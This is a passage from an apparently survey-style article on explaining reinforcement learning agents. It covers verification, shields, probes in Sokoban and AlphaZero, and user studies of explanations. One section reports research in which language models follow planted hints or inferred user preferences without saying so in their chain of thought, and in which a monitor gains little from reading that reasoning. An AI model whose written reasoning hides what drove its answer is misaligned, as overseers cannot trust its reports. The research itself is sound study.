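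The last two results are the weakest, because they don't establish anything about what happens on the screen or the track. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that a policy may resist small disturbances at every step and still cause an accident, because small errors add up over a long episode.

In the simplified Pong, the first attempt at a proof failed. The computer found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one question to the top of the tree, ran the check again and obtained the proof in under five seconds. The original network didn't make this mistake, but they note that they cannot know whether it makes others. A proof about the copy guarantees nothing about the network, and a fault in the copy doesn't show that the network has it. The guarantee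 applies to the agent only if engineers let the tree, rather than the network, control it.

High returns don't replace a proof either. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked decision trees for CartPole by following whole ranges of states, as in the example with the wall. None of the trees with nearly maximal returns passed for all 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. Some of these trees may still be safe, because the method can raise false alarms. It slightly enlarges the ranges at each step to keep the calculation manageable, but when it reports that a policy is safe, that result is a proof.

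VESPA uses the failures for further training. It traces each violation back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there. On CartPole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still less than half of an episode. VESPA needed two rounds to reach the level that the same procedure reached in ten without using the failures. On a version of MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. König and colleagues count this as safety, although no accident is involved.

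### Explaining a safety filter

Engineers can also leave the network unreadable and verify a filter between it and the world. Such a filter, called a *shield*, blocks actions that are too risky. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the risk of an action over the next h steps as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum covers every state s′ that may follow, and P is the probability of s′ according to a model of the world. The last term is the probability of an accident from s′ if the agent behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if its risk is no higher than a limit the user sets. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield permits only the safest one. With a limit above zero, some accidents remain possible.

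Shields are usually tables too large for anyone to read. Rieder and colleagues explain them with three small trees. For example, an operator might ask why a car 4 metres from an obstacle may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are safe and others aren't. The second shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. The third follows the consequences of keeping the speed and shows that the car would hit the obstacle even if it braked at the next step.

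For a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree representing the whole table had 555 nodes, while the tree that classifies situations had 57 and the trees for permitted actions had 45 on average. In the simplest motorway task, a single tree needed only 7 nodes, so splitting it had no benefit. Rieder and colleagues use size as their measure of explainability and haven't yet tested the trees with people.

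The trees show why the shield blocks an action, but not why the network chooses one permitted action over another. The guarantee applies to the network and shield together, as long as the model is right. Suppose the delivery robot's model estimates a 2% risk for the short corridor when the camera shows nobody, and the shield's limit is 5%. If the camera can't detect people in the dark, the shield will let the robot enter a dark corridor where it could hit someone, and the shield's trees will classify the corridor as safe.

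## What can be learned from an agent's network or its written reasoning?

A shield limits the damage a network can do but doesn't make the network easier to understand. Other researchers study the network itself. Before the delivery robot scores the two corridors, its network turns the camera image into thousands of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. A combination of activations might represent "people by the lift" even if no single one does.

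### Reading a concept and then changing it

Researchers look for such a combination with a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier:

1. Record the activations at the junction on many trips, and label each record "people" or "nobody".
2. Train the probe to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations.
3. Test it on new trips, and compare it with a probe that receives the raw image instead.

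Suppose there are only two activations, the learned weights are w = (2, −1), and a positive weighted sum means "people". Activations of (3, 1) give 5, which means "people", and activations of (1, 3) give −1, which means "nobody". The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could learn to recognise people by itself from any activations that preserve the image. The comparison in step 3 also guards against this.

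An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the robot may not use it. The short program with the lamp problem had a variable for people, but its weight of 0.1 was too small to change the route. If the network works the same way, a probe could detect people on every trip while the robot drives into them in the dark. Light and people also coincide on ordinary trips in the building, so a probe trained on those trips may be detecting the light instead of people.

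Researchers therefore also need an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and watch what the agent does. Adding w to (1, 3) gives (3, 2), which has a sum of 4, so the network now contains the pattern for "people" although nobody is there. If the robot then takes the long corridor, the pattern influences its choice. Any large change might disrupt a network, so researchers must also check that adding random patterns of the same size has less effect.

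### Does a Sokoban agent plan?

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model for looking ahead. Yet it solved more puzzles if it had to stand still for a few steps first, as if it used the time to think. The researchers define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using them to guide what the agent does.

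They trained probes to read two concepts for every square of the 8 × 8 board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each concept has five values (up, down, left, right and never). Each of the network's three layers has 32 activations per square, so a probe that reads one square in one layer needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The probes predicted both concepts far better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate while the agent stood still.

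For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type.

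| Layer | Agent's route: learned patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: learned patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The learned patterns steer the agent. However, the researchers added the "never" patterns at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would keep to a new plan once they stopped adding them.

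In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a similar representation that predicted an agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that the plan can be read without probes. Each layer of the network consists of 32 *channels*, grids with one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them hold parts of the route. In one such channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right.

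Wiping the memory of these 59 channels cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different, chosen action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for earlier box-movement probes.

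They also worked out how the network builds a route. It starts short segments at the boxes and the targets and extends them square by square. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a segment and erase its last steps so that another route can form. If two segments conflict, the one with the higher activations suppresses the other. The researchers used this knowledge to multiply the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level.

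There is strong evidence that these agents form routes in advance and act on them, but weaker evidence that they evaluate the routes. For evaluation, Bush and colleagues give selected examples in which the agent abandons a blocked route or assigns a box to a different target. The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found explains how a blocked route is dropped. But when two routes are workable, the agent takes the one with the higher activations, which is not necessarily the one with the better outcome. The claim that the agent plans is therefore well supported if planning means searching for a feasible route, but less so if it means comparing outcomes.

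Sokoban is also a favourable case because the network has a set of activations for every square of the board, a grid that a robot with a camera lacks. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. A readable plan could be useful to a supervisor. SPOT needs a simulator to forecast three actions, whereas a probe reads the agent's intended route from the network and might reveal that the agent has learned the wrong goal before it reaches that goal.

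### Learning new chess ideas from AlphaZero

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of and labelled. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues used probes to find many such concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Learning something new from AlphaZero requires searching its network without labels.

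Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, so for each position the researchers had the line of play it preferred and several worse ones. They then looked for a *concept vector* v, a list of weights that are mostly zero, such that

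v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every depth they compared, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse line. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 2) in the other. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 3 and 1, so it picks out what distinguishes the better line and ignores the rest.

Most vectors found in this way describe known ideas or fit only one position. The first filter tests whether a concept is *teachable*:

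1. Find other positions that satisfy the same inequalities. These serve as examples of the concept.
2. Take an early version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of them.
3. Train this student to imitate the final version on some of the examples.
4. Test it on the remaining ones, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

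The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the second tests for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set. They kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct its vector more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. A concept can pass the second filter and still be familiar to chess players, because the filter only measures how well a set of recorded games represents it.

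Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

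| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated to that same square. The pawn move weakens the king so much that White can later sacrifice the queen and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterwards.

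Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because this mix of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain probably still isn't zero, but it could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

More seriously, the experiment with people lacks the control that the researchers used for the student networks. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, so the improvement may come from a general lesson such as "look for strange moves". The researchers mention this possibility but think players of this calibre look for such moves anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier, since a random split of so few puzzles doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. And because each grandmaster studied different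 concepts, we can't tell from the scores whether a grandmaster learned quickly or had easier concepts to learn.

Schut and colleagues fairly call their study a proof of concept, but few other studies of agents treat discovery as an aim and test what they find on people who could recognise something new. The study partly succeeded, if success means that an expert can state the finding and use it without the agent. The grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves, but the researchers doubt that their own descriptions fully capture the concepts.

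### When the agent writes down its reasoning

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning to solve problems. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, then gives an answer and receives a reward if the answer is right. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a piece of text. Because the chain of thought reads like an explanation, it seems to make extracting one from the network unnecessary.

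Whether written reasoning explains an answer depends on its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely the text matches what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the network showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing the intermediate value 0.8 because it led to 4.

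Nobody knows everything that determines a model's answer, so researchers usually plant one influence and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) compared three models trained to reason by reinforcement learning with seven ordinary ones. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". For the cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer, another language model judged whether the reasoning described the cue's influence. Merely repeating the cue didn't count.

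| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square that marks the right answer in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it earlier | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

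The reasoning models did much better, but for most cues they still left out the influence more often than they mentioned it. The true rates of mentioning it may be somewhat higher, because some of the answers counted may have changed for reasons other than the cue. Models changed 1–5% of their answers even without a meaningful cue, compared with about 10–30% with one.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 newer models in a setting closer to the work of an assistant. The cue is a preference of the user, for instance a political leaning. It appears either in the user's message or in material that a tool returns, such as emails. It is either a plain summary or raw material from which the model has to infer the preference. The researchers then measured how often the answer takes the user's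 side without any record in the reasoning of a decision to do so:

unrecorded = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those with a record)

If half the answers match the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers match the preference without the reasoning recording the decision.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from a user message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. The rate of unrecorded matches was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for user messages. An instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because recording got worse for user messages.

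These figures don't prove that the models concealed an influence. Every scenario appears with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would match half of them. The models' answers matched the cue in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the type of cue. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, which removes some coincidences but probably not all. If cues from tools influence fewer answers, part of the gap may come from reasoning that is correct not to mention them.

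Their other experiment avoids some of this difficulty by measuring how useful the reasoning is to a monitor. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna, another language model, to detect answers tailored to a preference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could read the conversation, the reasoning and the answer. Access to the reasoning improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in user messages, and by no detectable amount for cues from tools. A weaker monitor gained slightly more, at most 0.027. For this task, the reasoning contained little that the monitor couldn't infer from the conversation and the answer.

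### Which methods carry over to language models?

Changing the situation and watching what happens also works for language models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments in *Would this change your answer?*. In one experiment, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when describing a short piece of code. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30 attempts. The original names had misled the model, much as the lamps misled the robot.

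Reading activations without changing them has been less successful. Karvonen and colleagues showed a language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe activations didn't improve its predictions. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never included a causal link between them. This is the same distinction between a concept being present and being used. The researchers excluded interventions on activations because these could have revealed the answer, so their result isn't evidence against the method that worked in Sokoban. The tools have helped in other tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide a particular behaviour. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses internal states for a narrower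 purpose. It detects unfaithful text by comparing how the internal states and the written reasoning develop.

Researchers can also search for critical steps in written reasoning by altering or removing one step and seeing whether the answer changes, much as StateMask replaces moves in a game to find critical states. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important individual steps actually are with how important they appear to a judge. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed, so the later steps may look like reasoning but don't affect the answer.

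Reward decomposition is much less useful here because a reward for a correct answer has no natural parts. Copying a whole language model into a decision tree that people could read is also unlikely to work, since even the tree for a simulated two-legged runner needed thousands of nodes.

Developers can also try to train models to write more faithful reasoning, but results so far are mixed. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% just by copying them. Several changes to the training method made the reasoning more faithful. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a model trained with its method names the hint it followed, while models trained with most of the alternative methods invent a justification. But *Why2Speak* (2026) found no measurable improvement from rewarding answers that depend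 on the written reasoning, probably because the model could earn the reward if its answers depended only on some reasoning text being present, whatever the text said.

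## Do explanations help people predict, correct or work with agents?

An explanation can match an agent's network closely and still not help its reader. It helps only if the reader predicts more of the agent's actions, steps in at the right moments or gets more done alongside it. Few researchers check this. Saulières found that only 55 of 238 papers included user studies, and that only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method. Milani and colleagues had earlier found user studies in 16 of 74 papers, almost the same share. So for most published methods, we don't know whether they help people or whether a simpler method would help more.

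### Opinions and performance

Gyevnar and Towers distinguish between subjective and objective measures of an explanation. *Subjective* measures record people's opinions, such as how satisfied or confident they feel, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. *Objective* measures record what people can do with the explanation. The table applies their proposed objective measures to the delivery robot.

| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
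|---|---|---|
| Next action | Say which corridor the robot will take | The answer may be easy to guess, and the explanation mustn't reveal it |
| Goal | Pick the robot's reward from a list | Researchers have to train a separate agent for every goal on the list |
| Sub-goal | Say what the robot is trying to do in its next few moves | Researchers don't agree on what a sub-goal is |
| Counterfactual | Name a change that would send the robot the other way | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
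| Task score | Deliver parcels together with the robot | A team may do well without any explanation |
| Conflict | Do the same, while researchers count how often the two get in each other's way | Conflicts are hard to measure |
| Time taken | Answer or work against the clock | Times vary a lot for unrelated reasons |

Opinions are easier to collect, and they matter because people won't use an explanation they strongly dislike. But the answers depend on how researchers phrase the question and whom they ask. Gyevnar and Towers object that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose. The observer who concluded from 100 trips that the robot avoids people would probably have rated that explanation highly.

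### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

Few studies show the gap between opinions and performance as clearly as Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They used Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and during that time she can eat them too. The researchers trained four agents with different rewards:

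- *Eat dots*: 1 point for every dot.
- *Hunt*: 1 point for every energy pill and every blue ghost eaten.
- *Survive*: half a point for every time step without losing a life.
- *Die*: minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by getting caught quickly.

They included the last goal because developers also need to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

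They then showed 100 online participants moments from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. The explanation was either a clip of the agent in a similar situation during training, a text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming its next action, or a saliency map made with SARFA. Each participant answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind.

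| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers that were "confident" or "very confident" | Correct among those | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip from training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time on average, and usually between 21% and 29% of the time over 400 answers. Luck alone could explain the results for the next action and the saliency map. Only the clips helped with all four goals. With clips, 44 participants identified at least three of their four agents. With saliency maps, 5 did, which is about as many as would by guessing.

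The clips worked less well for goals that lead to similar behaviour. When the agent was trying to eat dots, participants answered "hunting" 46 times and were right only 41 times, perhaps because an agent on its way to an energy pill also eats dots. When the agent was trying to die, they were right 45 times but answered "hunting" 28 times, perhaps because running towards a ghost looks much the same in both cases.

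One goal raised the overall accuracy for expected rewards to 34.9%. Participants recognised the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, but averaged just under 30% on the other three goals. Dying was the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus signs could pick it without understanding the rest of the chart. To tell the other goals apart, participants had to work out what the size and frequency of the positive rewards implied.

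The sentence naming the next action also seemed to work for one goal, since participants recognised the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, and random guessing at that rate would identify this agent about 36% of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

Saliency maps misled people more systematically. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, people most often said that the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues think the parts of the screen that affect a network may differ from those people consider important for the same goal, so a saliency map could suggest the wrong goal.

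Participants didn't notice how little most of the explanations told them. They were confident in more than half of their answers about the next action, but only 28% of those answers were correct. With clips, confidence was a better guide to accuracy, which rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Participants also said they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the clips, though the clips led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They gave their lowest ratings to the expected rewards, which led to the second-highest accuracy. The 231 people who compared decision trees with descriptions in words also preferred a description that had helped them less.

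The comparison between methods is less reliable than the finding about overconfidence. Towers had helped develop both of the methods that scored best. Several participants said the explanations or the task confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after its introduction. The study also had no group that only watched the agents play. A clip from training is a recording of the agent playing, so the 53% may only mean that people learn more about an agent's goal from watching it for a few seconds than from a still image with a caption.

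### Experiments with better results

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested their causal explanations with 120 online participants who only watched an agent play StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies. Participants first watched five clips, and those in the causal group could ask why the agent took an action or why it didn't take another. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action.

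With causal explanations, participants predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly, compared with 4.2 for those who had only watched. Another group, who learned which variables each action was likely to increase but not what those variables led to, scored 4.5. Causal links therefore seem to help more than additional facts about the agent. The gain is still modest. On the study's scale, which gives 2 points for a right answer and 1 for "I don't know", participants averaged 10.90 with causal explanations and 8.53 without any, while answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. Although the causal group understood the agent better, they didn't feel that they understood it significantly better, and they didn't trust it significantly more.

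Zhang and colleagues report a larger difference for the causal graphs of CausalXRL, but from only eight people, all experienced players of strategy games. The players predicted what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS. With the graphs, 8 of 8 answers were correct, compared with 4 of 8 when players had Shapley values and could look back at earlier moments. The researchers call this evidence exploratory. One player at first thought two arrows contradicted each other, and understood that they showed a trade-off between two types of unit only after the experimenter explained it.

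Better understanding doesn't always lead to better predictions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied 124 students without training in AI during a two-hour session with a simple strategy game. In each of 14 rounds, the agent attacked one of four objects. Participants predicted its choice and then saw what it chose. Along with the choice, one group saw bars for the separate parts of the agent's expected reward, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

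Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group did. Yet no group's predictions improved over the 14 rounds, even as participants saw more explanations. In three rounds, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. Some participants complained that they had too much to take into account, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, all four groups did no better than guessing.

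Combining explanations can help if the combination is short enough for people to use. In tests with 147 and then 50 online participants, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) found that reward decomposition and clips of what would have happened after a different action complement each other.

The largest gains come from research on teams of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) explain robots that share tasks but decide separately, each seeing only its own surroundings. In one study, 20 participants answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 of 6 correct with the researchers' new summaries and 3.1 with an adapted single-agent method that draws a separate graph for each robot. In the other study, 21 participants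 used answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict what the robots would do. The new answers led to more correct predictions for all three types. The average gain was two to three times as large as the typical variation in gains between participants, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

The comparison explains much of this. The new summaries list which robots do which tasks and in what order, so they come close to stating the answers. With the older method, participants had to work out how the robots cooperated by comparing several graphs. The older method's answers also leave out anything uncertain, such as that another task *may* have to be finished first. The studies show that explanations designed for single agents work badly for teams, but not how much either kind of explanation helps beyond watching the robots.

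Better teaching methods might help people when improving the explanations doesn't. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested a method sometimes used in schools, where pupils find the mistake in a wrong solution. Its 39 online participants learned from demonstrations how a taxi and a skateboarding robot choose their routes through small grid worlds. During practice, one group predicted routes, a second predicted routes and explained their own reasoning, and a third explained and corrected a wrong route based on a common mistake by earlier learners. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 people took a second test one or one and a half days later.

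None of Narayan's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ significantly in correct routes, in how bad their mistakes were, or in how well they thought they had understood. Between the two tests, the groups that wrote explanations improved slightly and the group that only predicted got slightly worse. The thesis's abstract presents this as better retention, but differences this small could easily arise by chance. With 12 to 14 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so there is not yet good evidence on whether writing explanations helps. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

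### What explains the differences?

Some of the differences come from how much participants had to infer. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match saliency maps to the Pac-Man clips they came from. Towers and colleagues used a similar game and type of map but asked participants to identify the agent's goal, which the map doesn't show. Boggess and colleagues' participants could find many of the answers in the explanation itself. A good score on such questions shows that people can read an explanation, which is necessary, but not that they can use it in new situations. Madumal and colleagues tested this directly with four clips that required participants to combine causal links from different examples, and participants did only slightly worse on them.

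The time span an explanation covers also matters. In Ms. Pac-Man, a left turn is compatible with all four goals, so an accurate sentence about the next action is almost no help in identifying the goal. If Towers and colleagues had asked participants to predict the next action instead, the same sentence would have produced nearly perfect scores and might have ranked first among the explanations. Causal explanations may have done well in StarCraft II because they connect the next action to its purpose, such as building supply depots to destroy more enemy units later. But covering a longer period isn't enough, since the expected rewards covered 40 steps and most participants still couldn't infer the goal from them.

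Differences between audiences are harder to judge. Towers and colleagues found that knowledge of AI, familiarity with the game, age, gender and education together explained only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. In Madumal and colleagues' study, experience with StarCraft II made no detectable difference. Participants' effort may matter more than their background. Anderson and colleagues gave a 20-minute introduction and allowed 8 minutes for most rounds, and Boggess and colleagues paid a bonus for correct answers. Towers and colleagues' participants typically spent 14 minutes on the whole survey, which included learning four kinds of explanation and answering 16 questions about goals. A safety officer who uses one kind of explanation every day might do much better with it than they did.

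None of these experiments varied the task, the time span or the audience on its own, so the relative importance of these factors is uncertain. The choice of comparison may matter as much as any of them. Some studies compared explanations with guessing, some with watching the agent, and some with an older method poorly suited to the task.

### Can game players stand in for developers?

Ordinary people are the right participants for questions about the receptionist. But she shares a building with the robot, whereas the participants in these experiments mostly watched an agent and answered questions about it. Even if they had learned to predict its actions, that wouldn't show that they could work with it more efficiently. There is very little evidence on whether explanations help people do that. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help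 Fix Bugs*, name a 2021 study by Paleja and colleagues as the closest to measuring a completed task, but the agent in that study followed hand-written rules, not a learned policy.

Most of the experiments test explanations on the wrong people if the goal is to find faults. Rachum and colleagues cite a survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that the main users of explanation tools in practice are engineers debugging their own models. These engineers can read the code, change the situation and run the agent again, and they usually know the reward because they wrote it. A developer who suspects a fault wants to know whether the agent has learned something other than what the reward was meant to teach, and has no list of four possible answers to choose from. A multiple-choice test about the delivery robot would include "it responds to the lamps" only if the researchers already knew about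 the problem.

Laypeople can find some faults in agents. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson and colleagues showed non-experts two agents playing Space Invaders, one of which couldn't see the position of its own ship. After watching both play, 57% identified the faulty agent, and 90% did after also seeing images of counterfactual states for each agent. Some of the improvement may come from having more time to think, since the same people answered twice. They also knew that one agent was faulty and could compare it with a working one, which a developer often can't do.

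The students in Anderson and colleagues' experiment had no such hint. Their agent expected large penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had sometimes acted at random during training and hit friendly units, and its estimates still included the resulting penalties. Eight students noticed that the agent overestimated this risk, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Half of the students saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that half is about 1 in 256. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the researchers picked the result out from 18 features of the students' descriptions. Still, nobody had planted the fault, and people would have struggled to find it by watching the agent play. The reward bars were also far from sufficient, since more than 50 students saw them and didn't mention the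 problem.

Experiments with trained participants are small. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) recruited 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. They had to find the event, such as being above another car in a certain lane, that made a driving agent switch policies. Eight could ask for clips of particular behaviour, and the other five used clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS. According to Rachum and colleagues, asking for clips made people better at identifying faulty behaviour. This is plausible, because someone who suspects a trigger can ask to see it, but five people are too few for a firm comparison.

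Finding a fault is also only half of a developer's job. Participants who report every odd-looking move will find all the real faults along with many false ones. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) therefore counts how many of the decisions that people report are actually normal, and measures how the agent's performance changes once the researchers alter them. Rachum and colleagues want to go further and score explanations only by how well they help to repair a broken agent. Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, works as follows:

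1. Researchers introduce a fault. For example, they train an agent with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, so that it settles for small treasures nearby, or make a cooling system's thermometer read 5 °C too high.
2. A developer receives the faulty agent and one explanation method, and may use the method as often as the time and budget allow.
3. The developer tries to repair the agent.
4. The score is the repaired agent's performance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

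For comparison, some developers get no explanation method and others get a description of the fault. An explanation method is useful only if developers do better with it than without one, and the results of those given the description show roughly how much a perfect diagnosis would help. The comparison doesn't require asking developers what they think of an explanation, or even whether they can state the fault.

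The developer in this plan is a language model that writes and runs code, which makes it affordable to repeat every test many times. Rachum and colleagues argue that the results would matter even if they didn't carry over to people, because such models do more and more of this work. But a method that suits a language model may not suit a person. A model can read a tree with thousands of nodes but may get little from a video that a person understands at once. In ALMANACS, an earlier test with a language model in the user's place, no explanation method did better than giving no explanation. Rachum and colleagues have published the design of EvalXRL but no results, so it remains unknown which of the methods, if any, would help a developer repair the robot that drives into people in the dark.

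## Can explanations help an agent learn from less experience?

Some researchers use explanations directly in training, rather than giving them to a developer who must find the cause of a fault and then retrain the agent. The explanations may come from a program, a person or another agent, and often nobody reads them. In *Explain to Gain*, Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues (2025) build measures from explainability research into the training process. They describe this use of explanations as under-explored.

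### Three claims and the evidence they need

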